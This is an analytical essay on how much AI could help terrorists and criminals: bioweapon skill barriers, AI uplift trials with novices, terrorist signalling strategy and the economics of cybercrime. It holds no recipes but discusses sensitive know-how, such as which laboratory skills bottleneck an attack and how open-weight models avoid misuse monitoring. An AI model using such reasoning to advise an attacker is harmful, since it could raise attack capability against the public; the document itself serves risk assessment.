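The strongest evidence for that barrier comes from state biological weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies them at George Mason University, describes two Soviet cases in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to the factories that were to produce them. Neither factory could produce its weapon until the designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, production of the anthrax weapon took five years. Even after a team from the institute came to work beside the local staff, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site.

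Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says tacit knowledge resides in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential to an experiment. A team's knowledge largely disappears when the team breaks up, and an organisation's lies in how it arranges its work. No single person can hold all of it. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces this view to an oral history she conducted of the American and Soviet programmes. She thinks analysts misjudge biological weapons because they reason from nuclear ones, where access to material and technology is the main obstacle. Since anyone can buy most of the equipment for biology, these analysts conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

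Her doubts about AI follow from this. A beginner can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right, and even perfect advice is written knowledge that somebody still has to put into practice under local conditions.

The Soviet factories, however, had to make a reliable military weapon in bulk, and a terrorist group might settle for much less. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also object, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and base their estimates of learning time on their own and colleagues' laboratory experience.

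| Laboratory skill | Time a beginner needs |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

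Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Many people have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. The staff at Stepnogorsk, however, spent their extra three years on the fourth skill in the table. The two sides could therefore agree on how long each skill takes to learn but disagree about which skills an attacker needs. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson found that information and communications technology had eroded parts of the skill barrier before chatbots existed.

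### Aum Shinrikyo

Few private groups have tried to make biological or chemical weapons on a large scale, and the best documented is the cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reports on a research project of several years led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the researchers interviewed key members of the cult at length, including some on death row.

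The cult had advantages that few terrorist groups have. It began as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and within ten years had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. It recruited science graduates and owned land where it could build laboratories, and the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

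Around 1990 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began work on biological weapons under Seiichi Endo. He had studied virology, but the cult worked mostly with bacteria. Over the next five years members tried several times to spread biological agents, and nobody is known to have died as a result. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and scientists later identified the bacteria as a harmless strain used in vaccines.

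The cult had more success with chemistry than with biology. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A follower with a master's degree in chemistry made small amounts of the nerve agent sarin in 1993. The cult then built a plant to produce it by the tonne, but the plant had repeated accidents and leaks and never came close to its planned output. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, one of whom died years later.

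In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near Aum Shinrikyo's main site, and the cult destroyed its stock and stopped production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts Aum among several cases in which the mere threat of discovery interrupted a weapons programme. Two months later, expecting a police raid, the cult's leaders hurriedly ordered a new batch for the attack on the Tokyo subway. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500. Asahara had prophesied an apocalyptic war, but after five years of work, with money and trained staff, the cult's two large nerve-gas attacks had killed 21 people.

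The cult's organisation contributed to this result. Asahara gave scientific jobs to people he trusted, and it was dangerous to tell him that a project was failing. Secrecy ruled out advice from outside specialists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees this as typical of covert programmes, where organising to avoid detection makes learning harder.

Aum's case disproves two general claims: that money and science degrees are enough to make a biological weapon, and that only states can make a nerve agent. But a single case is nearly useless for estimating how often such groups would fail. Even if half of all groups like Aum succeeded with biological weapons, a researcher with only one case to study would have an even chance of seeing a failure. Luck and bad decisions also shaped the outcome, and another group might have made different mistakes. An adviser who knew biology well might have caught some of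 Aum's technical mistakes, but probably could not have made Asahara follow the advice.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can be that adviser for beginners. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or been short. This one recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

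The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

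The results for single tasks lean slightly towards AI. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

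More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' argument about tacit knowledge in basic skills. Hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about combining those skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to put into words.

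In some ways the trial was easier for participants than an attack would be for an attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require them to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, and paid volunteers may be less determined than an attacker.

The low completion rates could come from inexperience with lab work or from bad advice. To find out which, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The task starts with choosing pieces and a method, which requires only a computer. The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 people who requested materials with choosing the right pieces. But many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, and only 29 people used a workable combination and method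 in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41 percent among people with a workable plan, compared with the 21 percent that the original count implied.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and then done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, the models' errors explain part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those errors. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

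### Why written tests look so different

AI had already outperformed most specialists on written tests before the trial began. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) then tested novices on similar written and computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science and programming experience typically did one longer task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time.

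The tasks and how people used the models must account for most of the difference between this result and the much smaller laboratory one. Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age can't explain it.

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and put them in the right terms. A beginner at a bench has to do all that before asking a model, then judge whether the answer is any good. Some of the models' ability is lost in this process even when no handwork is involved. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, people using AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

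The measured benefit of AI also depends on how much time the comparison group has. Someone with only a search engine may not find the answer in a few hours, but often will over eight weeks. Suppose that 70 percent of people using only the internet and 90 percent of those using AI eventually arrive at a workable plan, and that half of the people with a plan can carry it out. AI then raises the success rate from 35 to 45 percent, a factor of 1.3, even if it made the first day's answers four times as accurate.

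Trials can mislead too. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because participants are slow to learn how to use it and other developers need months to build tools on top of a new model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at cell culture, so it isn't clear that more practice with AI would have changed much. METR adds that the result surprised most specialists and led several of them to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Models also change faster than trials can follow them, and four new leading models came out during this trial.

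### What newer models add

More recent evidence suggests larger effects, though most of it concerns planning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that models give more useful troubleshooting help than specialists with PhDs. Without a comparison group, it is hard to attribute the novices' success to AI, since a few people in the 2025 trial completed all the central tasks with only the internet.

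AI developers run their own tests. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model included two biology uplift trials. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic concluded that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but acknowledged that this was uncertain.

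Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, noted that the human tests behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic has an interest in selling the model, and three people's opinions are weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

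Anthropic's precautions suggest that it doesn't regard the matter as settled. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biological tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that the company offers only to organisations it has vetted, because the model's skill in biology could do harm as well as good.

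Current AI models are still weak at some everyday laboratory judgements. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the evidence that scientists had when they made 20 real laboratory decisions, and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. The scoring was based on what the laboratory actually did, so sensible alternatives may have lost points. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that better training or prompting could close much of the gap.

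Professional scientists have noticed the same unevenness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests rely on charts and images chosen for publication, so they may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work.

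### Which limits AI eases

AI helps most when an attacker lacks information. Within minutes, and without a colleague's help, it can find a source, translate it, explain it at the reader's level and suggest why something went wrong. This gets more people past the first steps, as it did in the laboratory trial. It may help people with some training even more, because they can describe a problem accurately and recognise a bad answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems. Anthropic's trial with biologists is consistent with this, although it tested only planning. The laboratory trial offers little evidence on the question, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. AI may therefore remove the last obstacle only for a small number of attackers who were already fairly capable.

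Even with good advice, a group still has to obtain ingredients and equipment, often from sellers who must check their customers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls not only delay purchases but also force a covert programme to combine parts from different sources that may not fit together, and that every mismatch requires more experiments. AI might speed up the thinking between those experiments, but somebody still has to carry them out.

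AI could also shorten practice, as a good tutor can, but people learn manual skills by repetition, which takes time and uses up supplies. The table of learning times suggests that simple techniques take weeks to learn, so the need for practice will delay a determined attacker more often than it stops one. Where the work requires years of experience, learning it may still take longer than most terrorist groups survive, even if AI saves much of that time.

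AI could make an attacker's plans easier or harder to keep secret. A conversation with a commercial chatbot leaves a record, and Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids this. In either case, a chatbot may replace an accomplice who could boast, quarrel or inform. Secrecy is harder to keep once the attacker starts buying and testing things, as Aum found when traces of its work turned up near its buildings.

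CSIS says that advanced operations need trust, coordination and experience, which AI doesn't replace. But it also expects AI to let individuals and small groups do work that used to take more people. Smaller groups have fewer relationships that can break down, so AI could reduce the need for trust. This would help most with research, writing and translation. An attack that needs several people in different places at once would still depend on them showing up.

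A chatbot cannot act for an attacker who panics during an attack, but people also lose their nerve in the weeks before one. CSIS suggests that a chatbot could then act as a recruiter or mentor, validating grievances and encouraging commitment. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for technical help, because someone who talks to a chatbot about violence may already have been committed to it.

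How much these limits should lower a forecast depends on the method of attack. A biological attack faces nearly all of them, so AI that only supplies information leaves most of the work undone. A shooting requires a weapon and the nerve to use it, but little of the skill that laboratory work takes, so there was never much of a skill barrier for AI to remove. Hacking requires neither manual skill nor dangerous materials. The limits are strongest for methods that require both scarce materials and long practice, and forecasters should not lower their estimates of AI misuse in general by as much as they do for those methods.

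### Modest help with ordinary attacks

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks AI companies are wrong to focus on weapons of mass destruction rather than conventional weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Better access to information could prevent some of their blunders and make these attacks deadlier. He wants companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons and strengthen their safeguards against helping with such attacks, as they have done for weapons of mass destruction.

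Brobst supports this with two pairs of attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, far more than the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The Paris attacks of November 2015 killed 130, while the attack in San Bernardino, California, a few weeks later killed 14. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with.

The pairs of attacks are less convincing than the general point, because the attackers also differed in practice, numbers and trust, which AI does less to supply. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from army service as well as from manuals. The Paris attackers were a large team with the support of Islamic State, and several had fought in Syria, while the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, a smaller effect than Brobst expects, but agrees that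 small improvements matter where attacks are already frequent.

Suppose conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI makes it 5 percent deadlier, adding 400 deaths a year. It would take about 31 more attacks a year on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack to kill as many people, and nothing in the record suggests that this is likely. But if a biological attack could kill a million people, AI would add the same 400 deaths a year on average by raising the yearly chance of such an attack by just 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500.

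Neither a trial with 153 students nor a single case like Aum can measure a change that small. Brobst's argument is therefore strongest for forecasts of the number of AI-assisted attacks, since guns and bombs will account for nearly all the physical ones. Expected deaths depend on the probability of an event that has never happened, so a forecaster should estimate that probability separately instead of folding it into the general attack rate.

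## What a choice of weapon communicates

A group with the skill to use a new weapon may still reject it because of the impression it would make. Most terrorist groups are too weak to win by force, so they depend on changing what other people believe and do. Kydd and Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that terrorist violence is therefore a *costly signal*, an act that people believe because a group that was bluffing would be unwilling or unable to do it. If al-Qaeda had only announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the threat would have had far less effect than the attacks did, because even a group that could never carry out such a threat can make one.

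### Who is supposed to conclude what

Kydd and Walter distinguish two audiences. Governments can grant what a group demands, and people on the group's own side can give it money, recruits and obedience. Both audiences are unsure how strong and determined the group is, and whom they can trust. Kydd and Walter derive five strategies from these uncertainties.

| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants it to conclude |
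|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Enemy government | Resisting will cost more than giving in |
| Intimidation | Local population | The group can punish disobedience and the government can't stop it |
| Provocation | Local population | The government is brutal, as its retaliation proves |
| Spoiling | Enemy government | Moderates on the group's side are too weak or dishonest to keep a peace deal |
| Outbidding | The group's own public | The group is more determined than its rivals |

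A group's strategy should affect its choice of weapon. Attrition requires attacks a group can repeat for years, while one shocking attack may be enough to provoke a government. According to *Do the Means Match the Ends*, groups with limited demands use attrition, but groups that demand everything turn to provocation because they could never do enough damage to make a government prefer surrender. In a University of Nottingham thesis, Mihell Hale extends the five strategies to explain weapons, targets and casualty numbers, and argues that researchers have underrated strategy's influence on all three.

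A weak group also has to look stronger than it is. Hoffman and McCormick (2004), in *Terrorism, Signaling, and Suicide Attack*, compare terrorists to stage magicians, who show the audience an effect and hide how it is done. The group attacks in public but conceals its size, resources and location. In October 1983 two suicide truck bombs in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen and 58 French soldiers, and within four months all the peacekeeping forces had left Lebanon. The attackers could not have driven them out in battle. Kydd and Walter add that the United States had little at stake in Lebanon. After the attacks of September 2001, it went to war rather than withdrawing.

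### What happens when the act becomes cheap

An attack can persuade a government that a group is committed if a bluffing group would lose by copying it. Suppose a government faces 100 armed groups, of which 20 are committed to a long campaign and 80 are bluffing. A concession is worth 10 points to any group, and the government will grant it only to a group that is more likely to be committed than bluffing. A committed group loses 4 points by carrying out a suicide attack. A bluffing group loses 14, because few of its members are willing to die and asking them might break up the group. The committed groups attack and gain 6 points overall. The bluffers would lose 4 points overall even if they won the concession, so they don't attack, and the government can be sure that any group that attacks is committed.

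When a machine replaces the volunteer, the points lost by attacking fall to 1 for committed groups and 3 for bluffers. If all 100 groups attacked, only one attacker in five would be committed, and the government would refuse them all. Most bluffers would then stop attacking. The number of attackers settles when 20 bluffers attack alongside the 20 committed groups. The government then has no reason to prefer conceding or refusing, and if it concedes 30 percent of the time, a bluffer gains 3 points on average, which exactly offsets the 3 it loses by attacking. Twice as many groups attack as before, but a committed group comes out only 2 points ahead instead of 6, even though it loses fewer points by attacking.

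A technology that weakens the signal sent by a choice of weapon can raise the attack rate. Serious groups have less reason to welcome it, but groups that lacked the resources for the old method can now imitate them.

The effect depends on which burden the technology removes. Hoffman and McCormick note that the bomb for a suicide attack could cost less than $150, so the volunteer's sacrifice made the attack convincing, not the money spent. A drone that flies itself to the target removes that sacrifice, while a chatbot that saves the planners a week of reading does not.

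Even then, the group loses only a way to show its determination. In a campaign of attrition, the government also cares how much more damage is to come, and a group with cheap drones can plausibly threaten a lot. This advantage would shrink if every rival group had the same drones, because conceding to one of them would do little to stop the attacks.

### Visible, attributable and tolerable

People can draw conclusions from an attack only if they hear about it. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes terrorism as theatre aimed at the people watching, and Hoffman and McCormick say terrorist groups begin to disappear as a political force when they fall out of the headlines. Terrorists therefore have a reason to prefer loud, photogenic methods to quiet sabotage.

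The audience also has to know who was responsible, and the evidence on this fits the theory poorly. Wright (2025), in *Why Do Terrorists Claim Credit?*, reports that the share of attacks for which someone took credit fell sharply over four decades, to roughly 14.5 percent by 2004. The political scientist Max Abrahms told Salon (2016) that groups usually claim an attack only when they can gain from it politically. Some unclaimed attacks may not need a claim, since villagers who live under an armed group know who burned down the police station. But with about six attacks in seven unclaimed, many attackers probably choose their weapons for reasons other than the message.

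Audiences can also misread an attack when they know who carried it out. Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010) draws on experiments by the psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people infer someone's intentions from the immediate results of their actions. People who see dead civilians may conclude that the group's only aim is to kill civilians, and that there is nothing to negotiate.

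Finally, a group's supporters have to tolerate its methods. In August 1998 a bomb planted by the Real IRA, a splinter group, killed 29 people in the Northern Irish town of Omagh. The killings outraged Irish nationalists as well as unionists, and the group declared a ceasefire within weeks. Hoffman and McCormick suggest that suicide attackers partly avoid such a backlash because sympathisers weigh the attacker's death against the victims' deaths. By that reasoning, a group that attacked a crowd with an AI-guided drone instead of a suicide bomber could lose support even if it killed no more people, because no attacker would have died.

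### Many people watching, or many people dead

In 1975 the RAND analyst Brian Jenkins concluded that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Other specialists widely accepted this maxim, according to Miller's *Catastrophe Update*. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), Jenkins argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population. He expected nuclear hoaxes and minor incidents sooner than a nuclear explosion, because they would cause political trouble out of proportion to their danger. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that he still held this view of mass killing.

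Low death tolls are weak evidence for the maxim, because many attackers are incompetent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that the most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero. Warnings are better evidence. The Provisional IRA and ETA often telephoned before their bombs went off, which reduced deaths and gave the police a chance to defuse them. A group that only wanted to kill as many people as possible would not have given warnings.

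Jenkins acknowledged in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977) that new kinds of adversaries might appear. His former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman challenged the maxim almost twenty years after Jenkins coined it. Later events, such as the Oklahoma City bombing, gave Hoffman's challenge a good deal of support. Al-Qaeda killed more than 200 people at two American embassies in 1998 and nearly 3,000 in September 2001.

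Al-Qaeda's attacks contradict the maxim but not the theory of costly signals, because the group wanted a large audience as well as many deaths. It also risked losing supporters. In 2005 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the group's commander in Iraq that the commander's filmed executions and attacks on Shia civilians were reducing Muslim support for the group. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2008), Jenkins still relied on such concerns when he urged American leaders to stress that a nuclear attack would endanger the terrorists' own constituencies.

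Aum Shinrikyo fits the theory less well. It denied responsibility for the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and because it expected the world to end, it had little need for outsiders' sympathy. Forecasters can therefore rely on Jenkins's maxim for most groups, but not for groups like Aum, which are more likely than most to try to cause a catastrophe.

### Members who want company

A rival view is that many terrorists don't care much about political results. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, argued that they are rational people who use terrorism mainly to form close emotional ties with other terrorists. Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, builds on this and quotes Abrahms's list of seven habits that would be strange in a group devoted to a political goal. For example, terrorist groups reject compromises that offer much of what they asked for, attack rivals with the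 same programme, and refuse to disband when their cause is won or hopeless. Abrahms also found that none of 28 well-known campaigns achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians, and the success rate was 4 percent in a larger count of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006.

If members mainly want comrades, they have little reason to look for the most effective weapon. They would be likely to prefer methods that involve shared training, secrecy and danger to easier, deadlier ones. Gwern thinks they do, and notes that al-Qaeda attempted few attacks like the 1998 embassy bombings or a 2010 plot against cargo planes, even though these were cheap. The bombings cost about $50,000 in direct expenses, and the group's magazine said the plot cost $4,200. On this view, AI that makes attacks more effective would not interest most members, and AI that replaces human accomplices would take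 away their reason for joining.

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues reply that a strategic account can explain all seven habits if it includes relations between a group's leaders and its constituents. For instance, a group has a strategic reason to attack a rival with the same programme if both compete for the same recruits and donors, the kind of competition Kydd and Walter call outbidding.

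The two sides also disagree about how often terrorism works. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Pape counted partial concessions, while Abrahms counted stated goals. A concession that follows a campaign may also have other causes. In a discussion on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians make concessions less likely because they strengthen hardliners.

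Even if Abrahms is right, leaders may sincerely but wrongly expect to win. In 1996 Osama bin Laden cited the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as proof that the United States would not endure a long fight.

The evidence on weapons does not favour the belonging view either. Bombing, which Gwern calls exotic and difficult, is one of the two standard methods, and it exposes attackers to less danger than shooting does. Koehler-Derrick and Milton found that a group's goals and size affect its choice between the two, which would be surprising if members cared only about companionship. Gwern also reports that middlemen steal money, so leaders ration it and demand receipts, which is another explanation for why groups neglect cheap operations. A lone attacker has no comrades to bond with, although an online community may partly take their place.

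Abrahms has since put more weight on leaders' political motives. He told Salon that terrorist groups are essentially rational political actors, "especially at the top". In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), he reports that operatives further from the leadership have more autonomy and are more inclined to attack civilians. So leaders may pursue political goals while many of their followers want friendship and status. The belonging view is better at explaining why people join and stay than which weapons they use, so it justifies at most a small reduction in a forecast of AI-enabled attacks.

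### Legitimacy, authenticity and AI

Using AI can itself make a bad impression. Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, who study extremism, warn in *AI Extremism* (2024) that supporters may respect a group less for relying on AI, and may regard its material, or the people who produce it, as inauthentic. Jihadist movements are especially exposed to both risks because, although a chatbot can translate a religious ruling, the ruling carries weight only if a recognised scholar stands behind it.

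*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) describes a dispute among Islamic State's supporters over the use of AI. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Others questioned whether Muslims were permitted to use a tool trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect the ban on creating likenesses of living beings.

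In June 2025, by contrast, the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal duty for every believer. It soon retracted that phrase but left the rest of the article in place, and it returned to the subject in the next issue. Some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadists. The detection program Pangram classified one passage, which urged readers to adopt AI, as entirely AI-written.

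These disputes changed how supporters presented AI but did not stop them from using it. Broekaert and Clarke say that jihadists generally treat technology as morally neutral, regardless of who invented it, and that Islamic State tends to approve a technology officially only after supporters have tried it. They also found users on the group's chat server experimenting with chatbots for help with explosives and cyberattacks. Boko Haram's commanders also consulted chatbots despite such arguments. Legitimacy is a concern mainly when an audience can see the AI, and an audience does not see the questions a planner asks a chatbot.

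Broekaert and Clarke note that the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had used smart glasses to scout the area beforehand, but the attack itself followed a pattern that Islamic State's supporters already recognised and admired.

### When the message favours AI, or doesn't matter

Novelty attracts news coverage, so some terrorists have reason to make their use of AI as visible as possible. Broekaert and Clarke think an attack using a home-made drone and open-source AI could have spectacular propaganda value, especially with footage from the drone's camera. Islamic State first used drones to film propaganda. Hoaxes could also work, as Jenkins expected with nuclear material. A group could falsely claim that AI had guided an ordinary attack and exploit the public's fear of the technology. The benefit would fade as such attacks became familiar.

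Other attackers have little use for the signal. A ransomware crew has to convince its victim that it can unlock the files, which it can do by unlocking one, and the victim doesn't care whether the crew worked hard. Hackers do seek status, but from one another rather than from their victims or the public. State-linked spies want to go unnoticed. A group that wants as many deaths as possible, and has no supporters to offend, will judge an AI-enabled weapon by whether it works.

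The table gives the direction in which concern for the message should move a forecast of AI adoption, leaving cost and skill aside.

| Attacker | AI that the audience can see | AI used only in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group that depends on supporters | Lower, unless novelty outweighs lost legitimacy | No change |
| Group that wants maximum deaths and has no outside supporters | No change | No change |
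| Lone attacker who wants fame | Higher while the method is new | No change |
| Profit-driven criminals | No change | No change |
| State-linked hackers | No change | No change |

Only the first entry is a reduction, and it could reverse quickly. If a group that other militants respect carried out a successful AI-guided attack and its supporters celebrated, imitators would no longer have to fear that the method would embarrass them.

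## Why profit-driven criminals reuse old methods

Most criminals who attack for money go on using old methods, even though they have no message to protect and so should be quick to adopt anything profitable. Most internet users also come to no obvious harm, even though many neglect basic precautions. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

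Security experts usually pictured one attacker facing one victim. If the attacker will try everything, the victim is only as safe as their weakest defence. This model cannot describe all internet users at once, because there are too few attackers. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) imagines two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers at the time, and notes that two billion internet users would still outnumber them a thousand to one.

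Attackers who target a whole population have to recover the cost of every attempt, including the failures. Their income depends on the combined defences of all their targets, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence. Their example is a thief who gets into bank accounts by learning the names of people's dogs. If it takes $2 worth of work to learn a dog's name, the name opens one account in 500, and each opened account yields $100, then researching a million people costs $2 million and brings in $200,000. A thief who knew in advance which 2,000 customers to research would earn the same $200,000 for only $4,000.

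### When a possible attack does not pay

According to Herley, an attack is worthwhile when E[*G*] − *C* > 0. E[*G*] is the average gain per attack, counting failures as well as successes. *C* is the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley argues that *C* can't be close to zero for computer crime, though many people assume it is, because spam would then drown out all other internet traffic and criminals would exhaust every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared.

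Some attacks are *scalable*, meaning that attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. A mass email that asks for passwords is one example. Most types of attack need some work on each victim, such as researching an executive to write a convincing letter. These attacks reach far fewer people, and Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that they are therefore profitable only against people who are worth much more than average. Attackers must also be able to identify those people from the outside.

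Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Let *d* be the share of people an attacker could rob at a profit, and *T* the lowest success rate the attacker can afford. When *d* is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. According to figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of research and millions of examples.

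AI could change this calculation a great deal, because *T* depends on cost. If each attempt takes $50 of labour and a success brings in $1,000, one attack in 20 has to succeed to break even. If an AI system did the same work for 50 cents, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times as common among good victims as among everyone else. A rough guess from age and address might then be enough. So some attacks that criminals don't currently try could become profitable quite suddenly.

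*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies similar reasoning to exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a program. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular programs and on ways of making money that work on almost anyone, such as ransomware. Language models could make small programs worth attacking by cutting the cost of each exploit or by helping criminals earn more from each victim.

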